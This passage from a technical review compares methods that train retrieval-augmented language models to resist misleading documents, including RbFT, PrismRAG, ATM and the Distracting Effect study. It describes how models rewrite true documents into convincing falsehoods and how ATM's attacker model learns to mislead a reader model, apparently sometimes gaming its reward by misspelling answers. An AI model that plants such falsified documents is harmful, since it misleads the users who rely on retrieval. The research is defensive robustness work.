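"Context-critical" questions, such as how many credits a certain course carries, are ones a model can answer only from the documents. Fine-tuning improved scores on general questions and web search, but it did not improve them on context-critical questions, and it lowered long-form scores by at least 0.10. The overall average fell for all three models.

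Misrahi and colleagues then added distractors to the smallest model's training by replacing the lowest-ranked retrieved documents with random ones. They did this with the short reference answers and with longer answers written by a teacher model, Mistral 7B. They also tried distractors with fine-tuning that changes only the parts of the model that control where attention goes.

| Training of Llama 3.2 1B | General | Biomedical | Web search | Context-critical | Long-form |
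|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Short answers, distractors | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Short answers, distractors, attention only | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Teacher's answers, distractors | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

With either kind of answer, the distractors slightly lowered the score in every column. The study's summary table gives an average of 0.58 for the teacher's answers alone and 0.59 with distractors, but these averages don't match the table's own columns. The detailed results give 0.60 without distractors and 0.58 with them.

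These scores come from normal search results, and distractor training might still be worthwhile when the results get worse. Misrahi and colleagues tested three such changes. They replaced four of the five relevant documents with random ones, removed the reranker (a second model that reorders the search results), or supplied 20 documents instead of five. For each change, they divided the number of correct answers by the number under normal conditions, so 1.00 means no loss. In the table below, the number before the slash is for general questions and the number after it for biomedical, technical-support and finance questions.

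| Llama 3.2 1B | Normal score | Four of five replaced | No reranking | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Short answers | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
| Short answers, distractors | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
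| Teacher's answers, distractors | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

Distractor training clearly helped when random documents replaced relevant ones, the same type of noise as in training, raising the ratio by 0.07 to 0.11. For the other shifts, the change ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.05. The restricted fine-tuning showed a similar but weaker pattern. These losses were milder than the collapse on AddSentMod, but again the benefit was largest for the noise the model had been trained on.

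A model can also have a high ratio but a low score. Multiplying each ratio by the normal score gives a rough score under the shift. For general questions and the teacher's answers, distractor training raised this score from 0.56 to 0.59 when random documents replaced four of the five documents. With 20 documents, it lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.55. Distractor training was therefore worthwhile only if searches often failed in the way the training had imitated. The evidence covers only one very small model and random documents, which are the easiest distractors to reject. Choosing the most misleading passages as distractors is a separate approach.

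### Why the teacher's answers worked better

The teacher's answers made more difference than the distractors. They raised the 1B model's long-form score from 0.42 to 0.61 and its context-critical score from 0.41 to 0.49. The 8B model improved too, averaging 0.66 across all datasets, compared with 0.58 after training on short answers and 0.61 before any training.

Misrahi and colleagues think that short answers force a model to change its style, because chat models normally explain themselves and much of the training goes into making them terse. After training on short answers, the 1B model's long-form answers contained only 5% of the words in the reference answers, down from 42%. The teacher's answers were closer to the way the model already wrote, so more of the training went into learning to use the documents. On biomedical questions with gold documents supplied, the 1B model scored 0.69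 untrained, 0.67 after training on short answers and 0.77 after training on the teacher's answers. Since the documents contained the evidence, the higher score suggests that the teacher's answers had made the model better at using it.

The teacher also saw the same documents as the model in training, so its answers matched the available evidence. If a correct reference answer is missing from the retrieved documents, the model learns to state things it has not read. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, suspect that this kind of mismatch hurt their version of RAFT. Their teacher wrote explanations from passages found by one retriever, while the model in training received passages from another. On 697 exam questions, RAFT scored 2.2 to 2.3 points lower than fine-tuning on the same explanations without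 documents. They noticed the mismatch only afterwards and have not tested whether it caused the lower scores.

Training on well-matched teacher answers does not guarantee that gains will transfer to another domain. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) applied RAFT to financial rulebooks from Abu Dhabi, with distractors from their own retriever. They left the gold document out of 30% of the examples and, unlike Zhang and colleagues, told the teacher to state when the documents were not enough to answer the question. With only 150 to 200 training examples, answer scores rose for all three trained models, but the improvement did not carry over to Australian case law. The rise is hard to interpret because a model given no passages scored within 0.011 of the full system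 on the same measure, even though it cited nothing and misstated the rules.

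## True documents rewritten to mislead: RbFT, PrismRAG and ATM

RetRobust and RAFT took their distractors from real collections, but a search seldom returns a fluent page that states one particular wrong answer. Researchers who want to train on such pages have to write them, usually by having a language model alter a genuine document. The altered document keeps the original's topic and most of its wording, so a model can't reject it as off-topic. The researchers also choose which fact to falsify and how many of the retrieved documents repeat the false version.

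This control lets them make every document false, which rarely happens in real search results. A model can compare one false document with four true ones, but if all five are false, even perfect reading will not recover the right answer.

### How RbFT falsifies a document

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on three kinds of defective document. Its example question is "Which album features the song 'Time' by Pink Floyd?", and the answer is *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

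- A noisy document is on the right topic but lacks the answer, like a general overview of Pink Floyd. These came from search results ranked below fiftieth.
- An irrelevant document, such as one about the band Nirvana, is a random passage from the Wikipedia collection.
- A counterfactual document states a wrong answer, in this case that "Time" is on *Wish You Were Here*.

Llama 3.2 3B writes the counterfactual documents in two steps. It first receives the question, the correct answer and the retrieved documents, and generates a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person, another date or, here, another album. It then receives one document and a prompt to replace everything related to the correct answer with the wrong one, in a similar style. A sentence placing "Time" on *The Dark Side of the Moon* now places it on *Wish You Were Here*. The model rewrites every retrieved document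 this way, so the false versions all agree with one another.

Each training prompt has five documents. Tu and colleagues gave each document a 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% chance of being replaced with a defective one, and set the model two tasks. In the detection task, the model labels every document as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or incorrect. It should label the false Pink Floyd document as incorrect. In the answering task, the model sees the same kind of mixture and has to reply "The Dark Side of the Moon", whatever the documents claim.

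The training questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Tu and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 other questions from the same three datasets and made the defective documents in the same ways, so the results cover only the kinds of defect seen in training. They also trained versions on only one task each. The detection-only version also had to be trained to answer questions, so its training data included ordinary questions with the original search results. The table gives Llama's average exact match in per cent.

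| Documents in the test | Share replaced | Untrained | Detection, ordinary answering | Answering with defects | Both tasks (RbFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 0% | 43.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Noisy | 40% | 38.2 | 45.2 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Irrelevant | 40% | 38.3 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Counterfactual | 40% | 32.8 | 41.3 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Noisy | 100% | 16.9 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
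| Irrelevant | 100% | 7.1 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| Counterfactual | 100% | 9.0 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 33.8 |

When 40% of the search results were replaced, counterfactual documents harmed the untrained model most, lowering its score by 11 points. With these documents, RbFT scored slightly higher than the untrained model did with the original results. Practice at answering among defective documents helped most when every document was counterfactual. In that case, a version trained only to detect defective documents scored 11 points below RbFT, though it scored slightly above RbFT with the original results or with 40% noisy documents.

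Some of the improvement probably has little to do with spotting bad documents. The untrained Llama scored 26.5% with no documents at all, so it could answer many questions that it failed to answer when all five documents were irrelevant. It was prompted to answer "based on the given document", and in one printed example, which asks which of two airports is closer to its city centre, it replied "Neither". The detection-only version was never trained to answer from irrelevant documents, yet it scored 24.3% with them. It may simply have learned to always give an answer. A model trained only on ordinary answering would have shown how much this contributed to the improvement, but Tu and colleagues did not include one.

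### What a rewritten document gives away

The rewriting prompt specifies a "fluent and concise" passage, whereas the genuine passages are fixed-length pieces of Wikipedia, and several that Tu and colleagues print end mid-sentence. A model could therefore learn to recognise false documents by their fluency and complete sentences, much as BiDAF learned the position of AddSent's planted sentence. *MemoReason* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests, that regenerating a passage can change its sentence structure and where the evidence appears. RbFT's test documents came from the same rewriter as its training documents, so the scores would include any benefit from recognising these stylistic differences.

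Incomplete rewriting leaves a different kind of clue. If the original Pink Floyd passage gives a release date of 1973 and the rewriter changes only the title, the new passage dates *Wish You Were Here* two years too early. Before an experiment on falsified passages, *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) removed some that never stated the false fact and others that refuted themselves. It also describes passages that were only partly changed, so the rest of the text still described the true subject.

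One of RbFT's examples has the first of these faults. The question is which Canadian city was home to the group that took over Roden Brothers, a tableware maker, in 1953. The correct answer is Montreal, and the invented one is Toronto. But the two supposedly counterfactual passages mention Toronto only as the place where Roden Brothers began. They name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, but not its home city. They are therefore ordinary distractors, and naming the buyer even helps a model that has learned where Birks was based. Multi-step questions are prone to this fault because search may not return the document containing the final answer, which leaves the rewriter with nothing to falsify.

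Another experiment gives little evidence that training on rewritten documents makes them less harmful. *CL-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B in three stages, first on documents that contained the answer, then on ordinary search results, and finally on results in which one document was falsified or off-topic. The falsified documents came from a rewriter instructed to change facts such as countries and years. For example, it attributed the 1969 film *More*, directed by Barbet Schroeder, to Pierre Cardin.

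In the test, they falsified one of the five retrieved documents at random. The trained model's exact match fell 1.9 points, from 58.1% to 56.2%. A model trained only on ordinary search results lost 2.0 points, from 55.7% to 53.6%, and the untrained model lost 1.6. Wang and colleagues describe their model as superior at combating noise, and it did have the highest score, but it had a similar lead before they falsified anything. The test was also mild. The rewriting instruction does not mention the question, so many of the changes may have left the answer intact.

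### PrismRAG: changing the names, places and dates

In *PrismRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues at Meta (2025) chose the content of their distractors more carefully. They had noticed that models confuse similar events with different dates or locations. Random passages would not teach a model to tell these events apart, so the team altered gold passages instead.

Suppose the question is "Who won the city's marathon in 2024?" and the gold passage reports that race. A language model first picks out the names, places and dates that matter to the answer. It then writes a vaguer question, such as "Who won the city's marathon?", and alters some of those details to produce a new passage. The new passage might report the 2023 race, with a different winner, so that it answers the vaguer question but not the original one.

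A second prompt has a language model score the distractor from 1 to 5 on its relevance, its power to mislead and its format. The format score covers length, line breaks and tables, because a reader could otherwise pick out the distractor by its appearance. If the scores are too low, the scoring model's comments go back to the first model, which tries again up to five times. Only distractors that reach 4 enter the training set, each with its gold passage.

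The scoring prompt also requires that a careful reader who has both passages end up with the correct answer. RAGShaper likewise requires that its distractors be distinguishable from the truth. RbFT has no such requirement. Its false document contradicts the true one about the same song, and the text may give the reader no way to tell which is correct.

About a quarter of PrismRAG's 10,342 training examples contain these distractors. The others teach what Kachuee and colleagues call strategization, in which the model writes a plan for answering the question, follows it step by step and then answers. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on both sets, then removed each in turn to measure its effect. They tested on 643 questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies real web pages, so the noise was of a type not seen in training. Their main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage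 of wrong ones, so a refusal scores better than an error.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused or incomplete | Printed score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 24.9 | 16.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Distractors and strategies | 62.1 | 22.9 | 15.1 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Strategies only | 59.3 | 23.2 | 17.6 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| Distractors only | 62.4 | 23.2 | 12.3 | 36.1 | 39.2 |

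The printed scores for the strategies-only and distractors-only models appear to be swapped. For the strategies-only model, correct minus wrong is 36.1, not the printed 37.0. The distractors-only row adds up to 97.9%, and if the missing 2.1 points are wrong answers, that model's score is 37.1. If the scores are swapped, distractor training added about three points and strategies about two, rather than the 2.2 and 3.1 that the printed scores imply.

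Kachuee and colleagues say that distractor training specifically reduced wrong answers, but in the same table, adding it to strategy training lowered them only from 23.2% to 22.9%. Correct answers rose from 59.3% to 62.1%, mainly because the model refused less or gave fuller answers. Differences this small are fragile, because one percentage point is about six questions and the model's word choice was partly random. Still, the ablation offers some evidence that training on invented distractors can help with real web pages.

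Across 12 benchmarks, including CRAG, the full method raised the average score from 78.4 to 83.8. A version of RAFT built from the same source questions reached 80.9. PrismRAG did much better than the untrained model on some benchmarks, such as PubMedQA (90 against 80), but much worse on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports (71 against 83). Kachuee and colleagues ran the ablation only on CRAG, so it is unclear how much the distractors mattered on the other 11 benchmarks.

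### ATM: an attacker that learns from the reader

RbFT and PrismRAG prepare all their distractors before training begins. If the model learns to handle them early, it learns little from the rest of training. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, tried to keep the distractors difficult by also training the model that writes them. This attacker was a Mistral 7B model, and the reader, which they call the generator, was Llama 2 7B. Both models are now old, but later work uses the same idea.

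The attacker is given a question and one retrieved document as an example to imitate, and is instructed to write a closely related document full of false information. The software adds several of these false documents to the genuine ones and shuffles the list. The attacker and the reader are then both trained further in each round.

The attacker's reward depends on how unlikely its document makes the correct answer. The reader sees the question and that one document, and the software computes the reader's perplexity on the correct answer:

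PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and pₜ is the probability the reader gives token t after the ones before it. If the reader gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If a false document lowers those probabilities to 1/20, the perplexity rises to 20. For each question, Zhu and colleagues take the attacker's documents that produce the highest and lowest perplexity. They use direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make the attacker more likely to write documents like the first.

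The reader's training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = answer loss + α × divergence

The answer loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning. It is low when the reader gives the correct answer a high probability despite the false documents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the reader's predictions for each answer token change when the false documents are added to the genuine ones. The weight α was 0.2.

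Much of the improvement on Natural Questions came from the second term. With α at zero, three rounds raised exact match only from 46.3% to 48.1%. With α at 0.2, it reached 54.2% after two rounds. Setting α to 0.5 made the reader worse than before. On TriviaQA, the best scores with α at zero and at 0.2 differed by only about a point.

Every test prompt contained five retrieved documents and five false ones. Three other language models wrote the false documents, so ATM's reader had not seen their output in training. The table gives exact match in per cent and includes RetRobust, whose model is almost twice as large. ATM's reader was trained on ordinary search results before the adversarial rounds.

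| Questions | Writer of the false documents | Before adversarial rounds | After two rounds | After three rounds | RetRobust 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Mixtral 8×7B | 46.3 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 47.3 |
| | Mixtral 8×22B | 48.0 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 41.4 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| TriviaQA | Mixtral 8×7B | 57.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| | Mixtral 8×22B | 59.0 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
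| | Llama 3 70B | 47.2 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 50.2 |
| WebQuestions | Mixtral 8×7B | 44.9 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| | Mixtral 8×22B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 38.0 |

Two adversarial rounds improved every score, by 0.6 to 8 points. The improvement therefore carried over to new writers, though all were language models producing the same sort of document. On PopQA, a question set that was not in the training data, the reader's score rose from 34.1% to 42.1% after one round but fell to 37.6% after the second, about level with RetRobust. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the trained attacker with a fixed one, so it is unclear whether training the two models against each other helped more than simply training the reader on false documents.

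The attacker's documents suggest that it sometimes earned its reward just by leaving out or misspelling the correct answer. For a question about Natalie Portman's character in *Star Wars*, the correct answer is "Padmé Amidala". In the first round, the preferred document claims, citing "unverified sources", that Portman secretly played a Sith Lord, and it gives her well-known role as "Queen Amidala". The rejected document also invents a secret role but includes the full name "Padmé Amidala", so the main difference may have been whether the exact answer appeared. Later documents offer names such as "Padmé Amidicla". A misspelling like this makes the exact answer less likely without making a plausible false claim, and nothing in the reward discourages it.

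Two projects from 2026 apply the idea to reasoning, using a single model as both attacker and solver. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes misleading hints for mathematics problems and then tries to solve the problems with those hints in view. A hint's reward is the success rate without it minus the success rate with it. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time alone and 30% of the time with the hint, the reward is 0.6. *Seirênes* also makes a comparison missing from ATM, between training on hints that evolve in this way and training on fixed ones. The evolving hints produced a better solver, even when a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written the fixed ones.

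In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), known as GASP, the model corrupts a stretch of its own correct reasoning and has to recover. With corruptions written by GPT-5, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 14.7% to 98.7%. Neither project tests retrieval. A model can check a misleading hint by solving the intact problem again, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone which album a song is on.

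### When every copy is false

If all five retrieved documents place "Time" on *Wish You Were Here*, they may be right or someone may have falsified them. The text is the same in both cases, so a model cannot tell them apart by reading, however skilled it is. It can answer correctly in both cases only if it has relevant knowledge from another source or the forger has left a trace. Otherwise, the sensible response is to abstain.

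PrismRAG and ATM avoid this case. PrismRAG's distractors always appear beside a gold passage, and ATM keeps genuine documents in the list and trains the model to answer correctly only when one of them is useful. RbFT does train on this case. About 28% of its training prompts contained no original document, assuming its five replacement rates were equally common, but the target was still the correct answer. A model can learn to produce that answer from these prompts only by remembering it, using a clue left in the documents, or guessing.

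When every document was counterfactual, RbFT's Llama scored 33.8%, higher than the untrained model's 26.5% with no documents. The false documents may have helped by reminding the model of the topic or by retaining parts of the truth, as in the Roden Brothers example. But training could also have raised the score without documents, and Tu and colleagues do not report the trained model's no-document score. The four existing methods they tested for comparison all scored below 20% when every document was counterfactual, so each would have done better to ignore its documents.

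Exact match doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. If RbFT's model always gave an answer, as it was trained to do, it was wrong 66.2% of the time. On PrismRAG's scale, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, it would score −32.4, while a model that refused every question would score zero.

PrismRAG's training made its model refuse to answer more often. When Kachuee and colleagues tested the model without documents on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 35.9% to 22.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 20.0% to 14.0%, and refusals rose from 44.1% to 64.0%. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, correct answers fell from 52% to 41%. They describe these results as better factuality, and by their score the model did improve on three of the four question sets. But it had become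 more cautious without becoming more knowledgeable. That caution is useful when all the documents are false, but it loses correct answers when the model's memory is right.

A model that relies on what it learned in training can also reject true documents that contradict it. When a company moves its headquarters, for example, up-to-date pages contradict what an older model learned, and to that model they look just like RbFT's counterfactual documents. RbFT and ATM both used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than the models they trained, so their tests contain few facts that emerged after the models' training. RbFT's better score on original search results shows that its model still used documents, but not that it would accept one that corrected an outdated fact.

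Other researchers use counterfactual documents to teach the opposite habit. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) includes them in training so that the model will trust the retrieved text over its memory, and warns that training on many answers a model already knows makes it ignore its documents. The same false page about Pink Floyd can train either habit, depending on whether the target answer is the true album or the one on the page. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found, in an artificial setting, that fine-tuning on counterfactual examples quickly made a model rely too much on its context.

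Reinforcement learning can train a model both to use accurate documents and to resist misleading ones. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) has a model answer each question with and without the retrieved documents, compares the rewards, and trains the model to favour whichever source did better, its memory or the documents. The method beat the best earlier ones by 22.89% on counterfactual documents, with no loss of performance when the documents were accurate. In use, though, there are no rewards to compare, so the model has to choose between its memory and the documents based on its own confidence, which is misplaced when a fact has changed since training.

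## Distractors chosen by how strongly they mislead: the Distracting Effect study

ATM rewarded its attacker for making the correct answer less likely. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz and colleagues used a simpler signal: whether a model tries to answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They scored passages from eight sources this way, then trained two Llama models on the most misleading ones.

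### The distracting-effect score

The model receives a question and a single passage. The prompt tells it to answer from the passage alone, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A passage's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to "NO-RESPONSE", so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. The test takes little compute because it uses only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", and the model doesn't have to write anything. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. They first removed any passage that contained the correct answer, or that implied it according to a checking model like the one in RetRobust's filter.

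One question in the study asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor written by a language model says that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon3 3B, 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. When Falcon3 3B was given the gold passage followed by this distractor, it answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", although the distractor calls that a misconception. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films had a distracting effect of 0.34 for Falcon3 3B, which answered correctly when given that passage instead.

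The score ignores what the model would answer. A model that ignores the instruction and remembers *Honeysuckle Rose* looks just as distracted as one that names the wrong film. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that memory should affect the scores of those passages about equally. That is reasonable for ranking, but their cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 also compare passages across questions. The score is also a poor guide for models that rarely abstain. Falcon3 3B often ignored the instruction, so most passages were scored as highly distracting.

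Choosing the highest-scoring passages may also bring in mislabelled ones, since a passage that gives the right answer in words that both relevance checks miss would score close to 1. Because the model sees each passage alone, the score can't detect passages that mislead only in combination, like the false chains that Bhuiya and colleagues wrote. Computing the score also requires the model's output probabilities, so it can't be done for commercial models that return only text, as Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*.

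Different models ranked passages in a broadly similar order. *Beyond Relevance* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the study, reports rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers conclude that the distracting effect is an intrinsic property of a passage, but that seems too strong because the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored anywhere from 0.04 to 1.00. Hard distractors chosen with a small model may be fairly easy for a large one.

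### Where the passages came from

Four of the eight sources were Wikipedia searches. Amiraz and colleagues used an ordinary dense retriever and a modified one, each with and without reranking the top 20 results. They took from each list the highest-ranked passage that did not contain the answer.

The modified retriever, which they call answer-skewed, looks for passages related to the question but not to its answer. It subtracts a multiple of the answer's vector from the question's vector:

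skewed query = E(question) − λ × E(answer)

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns airbags and the second for how much it concerns the 1970s. The question "When was the first airbag put in a car?" has the vector (1, 0.6), and its answer, "during the 1970s", has (0, 1). With the ordinary query, a gold passage at (0.9, 0.8) scores 1.38 and a distractor at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.96. With λ = 1, the skewed query is (1, −0.4). The gold passage now scores 0.58 and the distractor 0.86, so the distractor ranks first.

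For the real airbag question, the skewed search with reranking found a passage about the Porsche 944 Turbo, which in 1987 became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. Qwen2.5 7B gave that as its answer even though the prompt also contained the gold passage. Amiraz and colleagues set λ to 1 because at 2 the search returned off-topic passages, and at 0.5 it returned nearly the same passages as the ordinary search.

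Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other passages, four per question, each of a different type. The prompts illustrate the types with a question about which city has the Petronas Towers (Kuala Lumpur).

- A related-topic passage contains true facts about something similar. The example mentions a ticket agency for the towers with its main offices in Rome.
- A hypothetical passage describes an imagined or past situation in which the answer would be different. Here, planners consider the nearby city of Petaling Jaya as a site.
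- A negation gives a wrong answer and denies it, by mentioning that Petaling Jaya is not home to the towers.
- A modal statement gives a wrong answer as a guess. In the example, the singer Selena Gomez says in a quiz that she isn't sure but thinks the towers are in Petaling Jaya.

A careful reader could reject all four types, which isn't true of RbFT's rewritten documents. The modal type is close to RAGShaper's falsehoods framed as opinions. The types overlap. For example, Amiraz and colleagues class the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage as a modal statement, although it plainly denies the claim.

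### Which passages misled most

Among passages without the answer, those ranked higher by the search were more distracting on average, and reranking made the top few more distracting still. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that a passage wrongly ranked highly by both the retriever and the reranker is also likely to mislead the language model. Cuconasu and colleagues, in their work on positional bias, found a similar pattern with keyword search, where adding a reranker raised the share of questions with a hard distractor in the top five from 37% to 49%. But the reranker also brought in more useful passages, and Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy still rose from 51.2% to 59.3%.

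Ordinary search with reranking was the best single source of distractors. With Llama 3.1 8B, it supplied the most distracting passage, or tied for it, for 52% of questions. For a few of the remaining questions, the most distracting passage came from ordinary search without reranking. One of the four generated types alone supplied it for 28% of all questions, usually negations or modal statements. Related-topic passages were the weakest type.

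The score also predicted drops in accuracy when the gold passage was present. On Natural Questions, adding a weak distractor to the gold passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points across seven models. A hard distractor lowered it by 5.9 points for Llama 3.3 70B (from 81.1% to 75.2%) and by up to 11.5 points for the others. Trappolini and colleagues surrounded a relevant passage with four distractors and found that hard ones lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points more than weak ones.

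They also used the score to choose passages rather than to train a model. From the top 25 results, they picked the relevant passages first and filled any remaining places with the least distracting of the others. Compared with filling those places by search rank, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 10.6% to 4.9%, mostly by making it abstain more. The method assumes the relevant passages are already labelled, so the result is an upper bound on what better selection could achieve.

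### Training on the worst passages

Amiraz and colleagues built three training sets from the same 800 Natural Questions queries. Every prompt had five passages in shuffled order, and the target was always the correct answer.

- **Retrieve** used the top five results of an ordinary search.
- **Rerank** used the top five after reranking.
- **Hard** used one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones in half of the prompts, and the five most distracting ones, with no relevant passage, in the other half.

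They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then tested the models on other Natural Questions queries and on three question sets that were not in the training data, with prompts built in all three ways. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, separately for prompts with and without a gold passage.

| Questions | Training set | 3B, no gold | 3B, gold | 8B, no gold | 8B, gold |
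|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 15.2 | 51.4 | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| | Retrieve | 13.3 | 57.1 | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| | Rerank | 11.5 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 63.2 |
| | Hard | 21.4 | 55.6 | 32.0 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | None | 8.4 | 55.7 | 8.7 | 61.3 |
| | Retrieve | 8.8 | 62.6 | 16.6 | 73.2 |
| | Rerank | 9.6 | 60.3 | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| | Hard | 14.9 | 63.6 | 21.6 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | None | 38.0 | 79.2 | 39.8 | 86.4 |
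| | Retrieve | 36.9 | 79.4 | 56.8 | 87.1 |
| | Rerank | 33.3 | 76.7 | 58.4 | 87.5 |
| | Hard | 54.1 | 82.3 | 68.9 | 87.0 |
| WebQuestions | None | 21.4 | 54.4 | 19.0 | 53.8 |
| | Retrieve | 20.7 | 55.1 | 28.4 | 59.9 |
| | Rerank | 20.3 | 54.1 | 30.4 | 59.6 |
| | Hard | 35.0 | 58.7 | 36.8 | 59.7 |

Hard training helped most when there was no gold passage, beating the next best model by 3.6 to 16.1 points. When there was a gold passage, the 8B model scored 0.2 to 3.9 points lower after Hard training than after training on the better of the two ordinary sets. The 3B model lost 1.5 points on Natural Questions but gained on the other three datasets. Overall, Hard training gave the highest score in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the 8B model on PopQA, which scored 50.4% after Hard training and 51.2% after Rerank training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

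These results don't show that the strength of the distractors caused the improvement. Half of the Hard prompts had no gold passage, whereas an ordinary search missed it for about one in five Natural Questions queries. The Hard models were therefore trained much more often to answer without evidence. Amiraz and colleagues did not include a training set with weak distractors and equally many missing gold passages, which would have separated the two effects.

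### Results on ordinary search results

The overall scores also favour the Hard set, because many of the test prompts were made with the same method. The overall scores match the detailed results only if Hard prompts make up about half of each test set, although Amiraz and colleagues describe the mixture of the three kinds of prompt as balanced. Among prompts with no gold passage, the Hard share was higher, from roughly 60% on PopQA to 90% on TriviaQA. The next table therefore separates the three kinds of test prompt and compares Hard training with plain Retrieve training.

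| Questions | Test prompts | 3B, untrained | 3B, Retrieve | 3B, Hard | 8B, untrained | 8B, Retrieve | 8B, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Retrieve | 44.2 | 50.4 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| | Rerank | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 50.8 |
| | Hard | 30.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 31.0 | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| PopQA | Retrieve | 41.8 | 47.4 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| | Rerank | 45.2 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 57.4 | 54.8 |
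| | Hard | 27.2 | 30.4 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 42.3 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | Retrieve | 77.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| | Rerank | 80.1 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| | Hard | 56.7 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| WebQuestions | Retrieve | 44.7 | 45.7 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| | Rerank | 45.9 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| | Hard | 38.3 | 37.7 | 48.9 | 36.2 | 44.4 | 51.1 |

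For the 8B model, the advantage of Hard training comes entirely from the Hard prompts. On ordinary search results, Hard training did worse than Retrieve training in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.6 points, and on TriviaQA it did worse than no training. For the 3B model, Hard training did better on ordinary results for TriviaQA and WebQuestions but worse for Natural Questions and PopQA. The gains carried over to new sets of questions, but much less reliably to ordinary search results.

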